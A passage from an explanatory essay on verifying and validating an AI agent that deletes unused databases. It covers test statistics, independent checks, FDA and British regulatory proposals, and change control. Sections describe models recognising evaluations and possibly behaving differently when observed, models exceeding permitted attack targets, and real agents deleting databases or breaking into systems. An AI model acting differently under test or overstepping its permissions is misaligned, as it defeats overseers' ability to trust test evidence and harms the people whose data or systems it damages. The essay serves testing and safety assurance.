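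Someone else then reviews the evidence. The FDA considers it extremely difficult for people to validate their own work, and suggests that firms without an outside reviewer use staff who did not work on the design. For the storage-cleanup agent, an administrator who did not help write the prompt could count the delete commands again from the raw logs. The FDA also expects testing tools to be at least as good as the product. A scoring script that mishandles time zones could miss a wrong deletion, so the tester should first run it on a log that contains a wrong deletion.

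An ordinary benchmark run, in which a laboratory scores a model on a shared set of tasks, usually involves much less of this:

| | Typical benchmark run | TEST-1 as documented verification |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare models | Decide whether this agent meets REQ-1 |
| Pass mark | Often none, since a higher score is simply better | No wrong delete command in 3,000 runs |
| Product under test | A model with a standard set of tools | The exact agent the company will use |
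| Results | A score, sometimes with transcripts | Tool calls and connection logs from every run |
| Interrupted runs | Testers may repeat or drop them | The tester keeps and explains them |
| Review | Often only by the team that ran it | A recount by someone who did not build the agent |

A benchmark score might measure the wrong thing even if a laboratory runs the benchmark to the stricter standard. Mirto and colleagues note that agent benchmarks mostly score whether the agent finishes the task and give less weight to the steps it takes. An agent could therefore score well by freeing all the storage the company wanted, even if it deleted the payroll records in the process.

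### How many clean runs support a claim

Let *p* be the probability that the agent attempts a wrong deletion in one run. The probability of a clean run is then 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a test of 50 runs comes out clean 95 per cent of the time. The developer needs a test that such an agent would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

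(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom is very nearly −*p*. The number of clean runs needed is therefore

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The table applies this to the storage-cleanup agent, assuming that each test run costs $2.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Cost | Time the agent would take to do as many real runs | Wrong attempts a year the claim still allows |
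|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $6,000 | 6 weeks | 26 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $60,000 | 60 weeks | 2.6 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $600,000 | 11½ years | 0.26 |

"95% confidence" means that an agent that attempts a wrong deletion once in 1,000 runs, or more often, would pass at most one such test in 20. It does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

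The 3,000 clean runs in TEST-1 support only the first row, the rate assumed in the earlier calculations. For $6,000, the developer therefore has evidence that the model is no worse than assumed. To claim no more than one wrong attempt a year, the developer would need 78,000 clean runs, which would cost $156,000.

The same arithmetic helps in reading published results. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent. Even ten runs without a failure would establish that the rate had fallen, because a model with the older rate would achieve that only about once in 700 tries. Showing how low the new rate is takes more runs. No failures in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent,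 and no failures in 3,000 with a rate of 0.1 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. If the tester runs the agent 100 times on each of 30 databases, the result is strong evidence about those 30 but much weaker evidence about the company's other databases. The FDA's guidance describes a better approach called statistical testing, in which testers generate large numbers of random cases that follow the expected pattern of use. They can also generate cases from patterns of hazardous or malicious use. For this agent, the random cases should include databases that people open once a year, in about the same proportion as the company has them, and a separate set of cases should concentrate on those databases.

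### What one failure does to the claim

Suppose the agent attempts one wrong deletion in 3,000 runs. The test has failed, and the data now support only a weaker claim. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.74, so the data support the claim that the rate of wrong attempts is below roughly 1 in 630, or 41 a year.

After one failure, the tester may want to continue to 4,750 runs, which would support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if there were no second failure. This is legitimate if the protocol specified 4,750 runs and allowed one failure from the start. If the tester decides to continue only after seeing the failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. Repeating the whole test is worse, because after 14 attempts such an agent would more likely than not have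 passed once by luck. A file containing only that pass would look perfect, so the record has to include every attempt.

More often, the developer will change the prompt to fix the fault. The 2,999 clean runs then belong to an earlier version of the agent. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software. According to the paper, only another long run without failure can give confidence in the repair, and here that costs another $6,000.

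An agent also has to perform much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it will still fail a 3,000-run test 63 per cent of the time.

### The limits of testing

Aircraft engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, an engineer testing one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

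Fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

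They also give a rule that is easier to remember than 3 ÷ *p*. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it work without failure for some period, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next period of the same length. So after 3,000 clean runs, the storage-cleanup agent has an even chance of attempting a wrong deletion in its next 3,000 runs, or six weeks of use. By the same formula, it has about a 10 per cent chance of completing a year without one.

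A careful development process with a record of success is useful evidence and can make an observer more optimistic about an agent, but it comes nowhere near a guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company that has used a method *n* times, succeeded every time, and knows nothing else about the method. Its chance of success next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successful agents built under design controls would give the eleventh a 92 per cent chance, and even that figure assumes that all eleven projects are alike.

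Agents are easier to test than aircraft in that they handle inputs less often. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second for hours, whereas the storage-cleanup agent does 500 separate runs a week. The developer can also test hundreds of copies at once. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception. A system that receives one input a month could, in theory, meet their aircraft standard after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to test and that someone has to judge every answer. A script can check the results of TEST-1 using the connection log, so the main limit on testing is money.

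Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but argued that doubts about the test set-up and the method for deciding pass or fail then matter more. After 300,000 clean runs, a faulty scoring script may be a more likely explanation than a nearly perfect agent. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence the developer has the resources to gather.

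### Combining the model with an outside check

RC-1 offers a way around part of this limit. Multiplying the failure rates of two complicated programs is unsafe because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed that a different multiplication works when one part is complicated and the other is simple enough that it might have no faults.

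A check with no faults will stop every wrong deletion, however hard the case. If the check does have a fault, the developer can assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the model does. The probability of a wrong deletion on a given run is therefore at most

(probability that the model attempts it) × (probability that the check has a fault)

Suppose the 3,000 runs support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the model, and reviewers who have studied the check estimate a 1 in 100 chance that it has a relevant fault. The combined figure is 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing the whole agent would have taken 300,000 runs and cost $600,000.

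The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and the designers claimed only that it would fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor. Some heart pacemakers also have a basic hardware circuit behind more complex software.

The 1 in 100 is a judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby accept that reviewers' doubts about the two parts may be connected. The check must also be faultless, meaning that it never permits the harm. It fails this condition for HAZ-1 because it trusts an "expired" mark that can be wrong. Its chance of having a relevant fault is then 100 per cent, so multiplying by that chance does not lower the estimated risk. The claim that the check is faultless is more plausible for REQ-1 alone, once the program reads the connection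 log before each deletion, provided that the log is complete.

The log adds a third condition to the program. If each condition can be met, unmet or missing, there are 27 combinations, still few enough to test them all. The tester should also try awkward dates, such as a connection exactly 30 days ago in another time zone.

A mathematical proof could cover every possible date. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system to suit them, which is another reason to keep the check short. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings. A proof would therefore not reveal that one of the company's servers had stopped writing to the connection log.

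### What the mismatch study adds

Mirto and colleagues describe five mismatches between classical testing and agents, and these affect what the record must contain. The table gives their proposed remedy for each and a way to apply it here.

| Mismatch | What they say the evidence needs | In TEST-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same test can give different results | A statement of how much variation is acceptable | The agent may take any route that contains no wrong delete command |
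| Working parts can combine into a failure | Tests of whole runs | The model, memory and tools run together |
| Goals are hard to specify | Limits on actions, checks during operation and realistic scenarios | The 30-day rule stands in for "unused" |
| Real conditions keep changing | Simulation, hostile cases and monitoring | Some cases have half-loaded usage records or malicious instructions in project notes |
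| Evidence goes out of date | Renewed evidence after changes | A new model version starts the count again at zero |

Mirto and colleagues regard some of this as familiar. Engineers who test physical control systems already deal with changing surroundings, and programmers have long tested software that behaves unpredictably. They consider three problems specific to agents, or worse in them: an open-ended choice of actions, tools that communicate in ordinary language, and memory that changes behaviour over time.

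Much of classical testing still applies to agents. Developers can test individual parts whose outputs are stable, check the connections between programs, and carry out an FMEA of a particular tool call. They can also use fault injection, deliberately making something fail. For example, they could make the snapshot tool report success without saving a copy, then see whether the agent still requests the deletion. None of these methods alone supports a claim about the agent's behaviour over a whole run.

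Mirto and colleagues selected 262 papers from 4,767 separate records found in five databases, and from citation searches and other sources. Of these papers, 105 were mainly about how agents behave, and 97 of those contributed a benchmark or scoring method. Only 14 of the 262 were mainly about whether evidence remains valid over time, so a developer will find many ways to score an agent but few ways to decide when a score is no longer valid. Most of the 262 papers used simulated environments, while 54 used real ones.

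One reviewer did all the screening, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected papers. The team did not assess the quality of the studies either, so the counts show where researchers have published, not which methods work. Ge and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their survey, with many controlled evaluations and less evidence from sustained operation.

### Agents that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. An AI model may not, because it can sometimes tell the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies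 did better than its predecessors.

The companies report related findings in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Models do not always mention that they suspect a test. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found signs that it was considering the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

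Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on models with public weights, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five models' rates of complying with requests differed by more than 1 per cent depending on whether they believed they were being observed.

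A gap of 1 per cent would be ten times the rate that TEST-1 is meant to rule out, even though it would be small in most research. An agent that detects a test might take more care, or it might take less because it concludes that the databases are fake and deleting them does no harm.

Suppose the agent recognises 90 per cent of the 3,000 test runs as tests and never makes a mistake in those, but does not suspect a test in real use. Only the other 300 runs then provide evidence about real use, and 300 clean runs support an error rate below 1 in 100. The file would still show 3,000 passes, but the agent could attempt 260 wrong deletions a year. The tester can't correct for this by removing the affected runs, because the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

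A clean record is therefore still evidence, but only of how the agent behaves under test conditions. OpenAI made a similar point in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and said readers should consider that absence together with the findings on test recognition.

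### Making the evidence harder to undermine

The developer could make tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from real use. Invented databases named "test_01" to "test_30", all created on the same afternoon, are easy to spot. The developer could instead copy a week of the company's usage records, project notes and owners' messages, with personal data protected, and run the agent on the copies. Before the agent's first release, the developer could draw on the company's records of databases that staff considered deleting by hand.

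The developer can also measure how convincing the test is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues released their method as an open tool, which a tester could use to ask several models to separate TEST-1 transcripts from records of real work. If the models do little better than chance, the result belongs in the verification record as evidence for the test. This evidence is inconclusive, because a failure to identify tests when asked only indirectly indicates what the agent detects during a run.

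Replayed conversations can also carry traces of the model that wrote them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real transcripts and had another model rewrite those messages, but how test-like a transcript seemed still depended on which model wrote the original. A developer who tests a new model on an old model's half-finished runs may therefore have the same problem, and would do better to start each run from the beginning.

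The other reply is to rely on checks that do not depend on the model's conduct. The RC-1 program cannot recognise a test, and it applies the same three conditions to a copied database as to a live one. If the developer distrusts the 3,000 runs entirely, the cautious course is to assume that the model attempts a wrong deletion every time, as the 2006 edition of IEC 62304 required for software. The bound from Littlewood and Rushby then depends only on the check. If the program has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a relevant fault, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will never allow a deletion that breaks REQ-1.

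No such check covers whether the agent's messages are true or how many unused databases it finds (REQ-5). For these, the developer still has to rely mainly on tests of the model, which may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

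## Validating the agent in real use and controlling later changes

Verification cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong. The storage-cleanup agent could pass all 3,000 runs of TEST-1 and still delete the figures that the accounts department needs in December. Validation is meant to catch such errors by trying the finished agent on real work. The developer can begin with old cases and move towards live use in stages, so that early mistakes do no damage.

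### Past cases

The cheapest method is to run the agent on cases whose outcome the company already knows. The developer restores the usage records, project notes and messages as they stood on 1 January last year and has the agent choose which databases to delete. The connection logs for the next twelve months show whether people opened any of those databases. If the agent picks 150 databases and people later opened nine of them, it made nine mistakes, even if it obeyed REQ-1 every time. If most of the nine hold annual accounts, the fault lies in the 30-day rule, not the model.

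The agent must not see anything written after the cut-off date. A note from March saying that somebody had reopened the sales archive would reveal the answer. The method also can't reproduce people's reactions to the agent. The owners of those 150 databases never received a message from it, so nobody knows which of them would have objected.

*VITAL*, the framework for agents in drug development, recommends similar tests. For example, one agent's rankings of hospitals as clinical trial sites would be compared with past choices, and another agent's enrolment forecasts with actual enrolment. Outcomes are the better standard where they exist, because an agent that repeats the staff's old mistakes will match their past choices.

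### Running in shadow

In a shadow deployment, the agent works on live cases and records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. Administrators judge the same databases without seeing the agent's answers, and a third person investigates each disagreement. This can expose faults in the company's systems that would not appear in a cleaned-up copy of the data, such as usage records that arrive six hours late every Monday. The agent also has fewer clues that it is in a test because the inputs are real, although it might notice that its delete tool never deletes anything.

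Six weeks in shadow mode gives as many runs as TEST-1, but six weeks in spring will not include the year-end accounts, so the developer still needs the past cases. The agent also sends no messages in shadow mode, so it never has to interpret an owner's reply.

### Limited release

In the next stage, the agent acts on a small scale. The developer might give it one department's databases and 25 runs a week, and have it move databases to a holding area instead of deleting them. Eight weeks would produce only 200 runs. By the 3 ÷ *p* rule, 200 runs without an error support a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 67, which is far too weak for REQ-1.

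A limited release is more useful for learning how people react. An owner who is tired of the agent's messages might write a script that connects to every database once a week. REQ-1 would then protect all of them for good, and the agent would have nothing left to delete. Tests on copies would not reveal this, because owners have no reason to protect copies.

Before the release starts, the developer should set the conditions for expanding it, such as a maximum number of databases that staff have to retrieve from the holding area. The release should begin in an ordinary department rather than one that volunteers, because volunteers probably read the agent's messages more carefully than their colleagues would.

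### How supervisors behave

If people approve the agent's actions, the developer has to validate their review too. *VITAL* treats supervision as effective only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell, for example, that half the usage log failed to load. Approval can also come too early, as when someone approves the agent's plan on Monday but has no control over the command it sends on Friday.

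The developer can plant a fault at each stage of a run and check whether the reviewers could have seen it on their screens. *VITAL* also recommends logging how often people edit, override or reject what an agent produces. If reviewers reject one request in 50 in the first month and one in 500 by the sixth, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The developer could find out which by adding requests that are known to be wrong and checking whether reviewers reject them.

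### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA discussed many of these issues in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. In it, the agency sets no expectations for future applications and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Covington thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away. The FDA published its first general discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

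The paper places each function of a device on two axes, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes in detail. The first is how independently the function acts. This ranges from information that doesn't tell anyone what to do, such as a heart disease risk score, through strongly worded advice to seek emergency care and actions that a clinician supervises, to fully autonomous actions. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the device does both with the same supervision.

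According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge advice by its substance, so adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive or lower the product's position. The agency would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling a patient what to do. Missing an emergency and sending every patient to the emergency department would both count as failures.

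The storage-cleanup agent would be near the autonomous end of one axis, but its position on the other would depend on whether it was deleting a spare test copy or payroll data. The grid helps to rank such cases but does not determine how much testing each needs. Covington points out that the FDA has not specified a level of evidence for each region.

The FDA is considering an approach to pre-release evaluation based on how doctors qualify. It begins with benchmarking, in which the maker runs the finished device through a large set of non-clinical tests. Innolitics lists ten elements, and makers would choose the ones that fit their product. The elements include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended scope, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when the same question is worded differently. Makers would set the methods and pass marks in advance.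 The judges would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, even if they were language models themselves.

Clinical confirmation follows, because a device can pass these tests and still do badly with real patients. The FDA suggests five approaches: past cases, shadow deployment, sessions with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies, which may be randomised trials. Not every device would need a prospective study. The stages above include nothing like the sessions with actors, but a company could have colleagues play database owners who send vague or contradictory replies.

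The agency also asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they take many steps, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to intervene. One of the ten benchmarking elements applies only to agents and covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has returned an error, and stopping to involve a person before an irreversible action. Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents and accepts that some may not be devices.

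### Voluntary files on foundation models

The FDA is considering a voluntary master file to help device makers whose model supplier will not share its documents. The supplier would send the file to the agency in confidence, and device makers could refer to it with the supplier's permission. Innolitics reports that the file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to how a gel capsule maker can tell the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug company.

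A file would not authorise a model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove that their own products were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to take part. The idea is hard to copy outside medicine because the developer of the storage-cleanup agent, for example, has no regulator to hold the file. An independent auditor could perhaps hold it if enough customers demanded one.

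### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring describe three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks against the original pass marks, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

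Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, has argued for this trade since 2024. It says a study before release measures one version of a product on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics fairly describes what studies miss, but it leaves out the people harmed by the failures that monitoring finds. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to accept it.

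Monitoring also works only if somebody notices the failure. If staff review a random 20 of the storage-cleanup agent's 500 weekly runs, they will see 4 per cent of its wrong attempts, or about one of the 26 it makes each year. They would do better to review every deletion of a database that holds business records. Even then, the accounts department might not discover a missing database until December. The trade makes most sense for errors that staff discover quickly and can undo, so the holding area would justify an early release better than a larger sample would.

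### A new method or new names

Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation. This is largely right for the tests before release. Lenz notes that makers of other devices already use similar forms of confirmation, and Covington finds no separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

Benchmarking does differ from verification if many products take the same test. Innolitics welcomes shared benchmarks because reviewers could compare scores across products. But a shared test on managing databases would not include REQ-1, and the FDA acknowledges that public tests lose their value once they enter a model's training data. So a maker would still need its own requirements, which Lenz says the FDA left undefined.

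The larger departure from design controls comes after release. Lenz explains that under the current device rules, a design change triggers new verification. But a generative product's performance can drift even when its maker has made no distinct change, so the FDA is considering tests at regular intervals. Lenz thinks the ideas for pre-release testing fit existing procedures, while those for post-release controls may need new legal powers.

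### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Much of the disagreement is about who should do the work. Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

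The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, gives the business view in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to set expectations for evidence. It also wants the agency to exclude software from the framework if it does not meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber says a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products or drive investment elsewhere.

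Similar divisions had appeared in earlier consultations. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device lobby AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update the routes to market. Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed new requirements.

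The providers' argument is strong for faults in the product but weaker for faults in how people use it, since only a hospital can see, for example, that its night staff approve everything a tool suggests. *VITAL* accordingly has model suppliers document their releases and the teams that build an agent handle its tools and logs, while the organisation using the agent remains accountable for its purpose, training and supervision.

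### The British commission and VITAL

Britain is further along because it has recommendations, not just questions. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, makes recommendations for a future framework, which are not rules in force. One chapter covers regulating a product throughout its life in proportion to its risk, which is also the FDA's general approach. Another treats responsibility as a matter for the whole health system, whereas the American provider groups focus on developers. A third covers trust, transparency and predictability. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that patients and the public consistently stressed human oversight and wanted accountability to remain clear.

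*VITAL*, published in November, gives developers more practical guidance than either. It has four layers, in which the developer describes the agent's use and risk, puts the basic controls in place, tests the agent's behaviour and documents the evidence. The tests cover the whole run, because an answer can look plausible even when the agent skipped a source or made a wrong tool call.

The amount of evidence depends on a risk score:

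risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × consequence

Autonomy ranges from 1 for an agent that finds text to 10 for one that changes its own decision rules. The other three factors are multipliers that start at 1 and rise when actions are hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. Organisations outside medicine can replace the effect on patients with another kind of consequence.

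The storage-cleanup agent plans its own steps and carries them out, so its autonomy score is 8. Multiplying that by 1.5 for deletions that are hard to reverse, 1.25 for decisions that are only partly explainable and 1.5 for serious business consequences gives 22.5, or "very high" risk. Another assessor might rate its autonomy 7, as an agent that only carries out pre-approved actions. The risk score would then be 19.7, or "high", and the agent would need less evidence.

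One axis of the FDA's grid ranks an action that a clinician supervises below an autonomous one. *VITAL* instead bases the autonomy score on what the agent could do if its controls failed, and counts human review as a control that needs its own validation. *VITAL*'s approach is safer for the storage-cleanup agent, given the risk of approval fatigue.

The evidence for *VITAL* suggests that its contents are sensible but does not show that it works. This evidence comes from 113 publications and other documents, a comparison of existing standards, and interviews with 18 experts from drug development, clinical research and AI computing. The paper then applies the framework to four examples, of which two are real AstraZeneca systems, described without their confidential details, and two are illustrations. AstraZeneca funded the work and carried it out with IQVIA and NVIDIA.

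The multipliers are illustrative too. *VITAL* reports that three of its four examples moved down a risk category when the multipliers had a narrower range. It describes a planned study of three to five agents, lasting 12 to 18 months, to measure whether different assessors reach the same category and what share of known failures the tests catch. It also proposes changing parts of an agent without telling the assessors which changes ought to matter. Until somebody does this work, a developer can use *VITAL* as a thorough checklist but should not treat its score as a measurement.

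### Changes after release

In its 2002 software guidance, the FDA reported an analysis of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998. Software failures caused 242 of them, and 192 of those (79 per cent) came from defects that makers introduced when they changed the software after its first release.

This shows that testing a first version well gives little protection against problems introduced by later changes. It does not mean that a change is more dangerous than a first version, since a product has one first release and may have dozens of updates. It also does not measure how well design controls work, because the FDA did not start enforcing them until the last year of the period.

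Suppose the developer of the storage-cleanup agent decides to keep snapshots for thirteen months instead of 90 days, to close the gap at HAZ-2 (the erasure of the last copy of data somebody needs). The procedure starts with an impact analysis. The traceability matrix shows that the storage settings are linked to REQ-2, HAZ-2 and TEST-2. The developer then looks for effects that the matrix does not show. Keeping more snapshots could fill the storage system, which would make new snapshots fail and cause RC-1 to block every deletion.

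Next, regression tests repeat earlier tests on functions that the change was not supposed to affect, in this case including RC-1 with the storage nearly full. Finally, someone with the authority to approve the original design reviews the evidence and approves the new version before it goes live. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much testing and review it needs, as the ventilator maker found with its slightly heavier disc.

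A team that went through full re-approval for every edit might stop improving the agent. Device makers can avoid some of the delay with a predetermined change control plan, which the regulator approves in advance. The plan states which changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks the changes carry. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Crowell & Moring advise makers to start planning during design, because the plan must be submitted with the original application.

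For the storage-cleanup agent, the plan might allow a new version of the same supplier's model if it passes the original tests with the original pass marks. It would exclude new tools, wider permissions and any cut to the 30 days in REQ-1. Agreeing on this in advance makes it harder for the team to lower a pass mark after a disappointing result, even with no regulator involved.

Model updates don't fit such a plan well, though. A device maker can describe a change it intends to make, but the agent's developer knows only that the supplier will change something, so almost all the protection comes from the tests.

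### When the supplier replaces the model

The developer first has to know that the model has changed. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes. The best protection is a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any replacement. Innolitics also suggests rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes.

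Running 100 tests a night at $2 each would cost the storage-cleanup agent's developer $73,000 a year. If the rate of wrong attempts rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a week of these tests would produce about seven wrong attempts instead of fewer than one. If the rate only doubled, the developer might not notice for months. Nightly tests are therefore a reasonable way to detect large changes, but they are a poor substitute for notice from the supplier.

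Suppose the supplier announces that a new model will replace the current one. The developer checks which requirements depend on the model's judgement.

| Requirement | What the new model reopens | What the developer reruns |
|---|---|---|
| REQ-1: no deletion within 30 days of a connection | The model's choice of what to delete, but not the RC-1 program's logic | All 3,000 runs of TEST-1, and a short check that RC-1 still understands the agent's commands |
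| REQ-2: take a snapshot and keep it for the set period | Whether the agent takes the snapshot, but not how long the system keeps it | The snapshot checks, on the same 3,000 runs |
| REQ-3: warn the owner and respect an objection | The wording of messages and the reading of replies | 300 runs with clear, vague and missing replies |
| REQ-4: refer cases with missing records or no owner | Everything, because the control is only an instruction in the prompt | 300 runs of TEST-4 |
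| REQ-5: find a set share of unused databases | Everything | The comparison with the administrators' list |

The 3,600 runs cost $7,200, not counting staff time or the work on REQ-5. If all 300 runs for REQ-3 are clean, they support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and the same applies to REQ-4.

The developer also reopens the hazard analysis. The old model may have sent one command at a time, while the new one sends several at once. The delete command could then arrive before the snapshot is complete, which is the timing problem that STPA covers. RC-1 should block the deletion, but the developer needs to see what the agent does next.

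*VITAL* sensibly allows the old evidence to be kept only where the system, data, permissions and pass marks are still similar enough. The tests of the RC-1 program meet this condition, but the 3,000 clean runs with the old model do not.

Validation can be shorter the second time because the developer can reuse the past cases and run the new model in shadow beside the old one. Staff then examine only the databases on which the two models' outputs differ, although they would miss any mistake that both models make. If the supplier changes the model without warning, the developer can withdraw the agent's access to RC-1 and let it propose deletions until the tests are finished.

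### The cost of a frozen version

A developer could avoid this work by staying on the old model, but that could cost more than the tests. Suppose the old model finds 240 of the company's 400 unused databases and the new one would find 320. If owners agree to delete half of the extra 80, and each costs $50 a month to store, switching would save $2,000 a month. That would cover the $7,200 of tests in less than four months.

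The company may also miss safety improvements, which can be large, as they were between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If the new model attempted a wrong deletion once in 4,000 runs instead of once in 1,000, the agent would make 6.5 wrong attempts a year instead of 26. RC-1 stops all but one in 1,000 of these attempts, so a year's delay would add only about 0.02 wrong deletions. The agent's messages have no such check, so none of the older model's errors in them would be stopped.

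The developer would struggle to prove the improvement in any case. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 4,000 takes 12,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $24,000. The developer will often upgrade because the new model is more useful and its test results were acceptable, without knowing whether it is safer.

An agent's surroundings keep changing even when the developer freezes the model. Staff change how they name databases, new projects produce unfamiliar records, and attackers find new ways to hide instructions in project notes. Suppliers also eventually withdraw old models. A developer who has skipped several versions then has to examine a bigger change and repeat the tests by the supplier's deadline.

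## Testing the controls against agent failures that happened

The storage-cleanup agent is an invented example, so the controls already address most of its faults. Real agents have deleted live databases and broken into other companies' systems, and these cases are a harder test.

### Setting a fair test

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects much of what people say after an accident. After an Amazon coding agent disrupted a cloud service in December 2025, an insider called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Jer Crane, whose company lost its database to an agent in April 2026, called the loss "not only possible but inevitable", Euronews (2026) reported. When AI companies' models broke into other firms' systems that summer, the security specialist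 Katie Moussouris was struck that the companies had not anticipated it better (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). All three may be right, but they spoke after the events, when hindsight bias could have affected their judgement.

Four questions make the judgement stricter:

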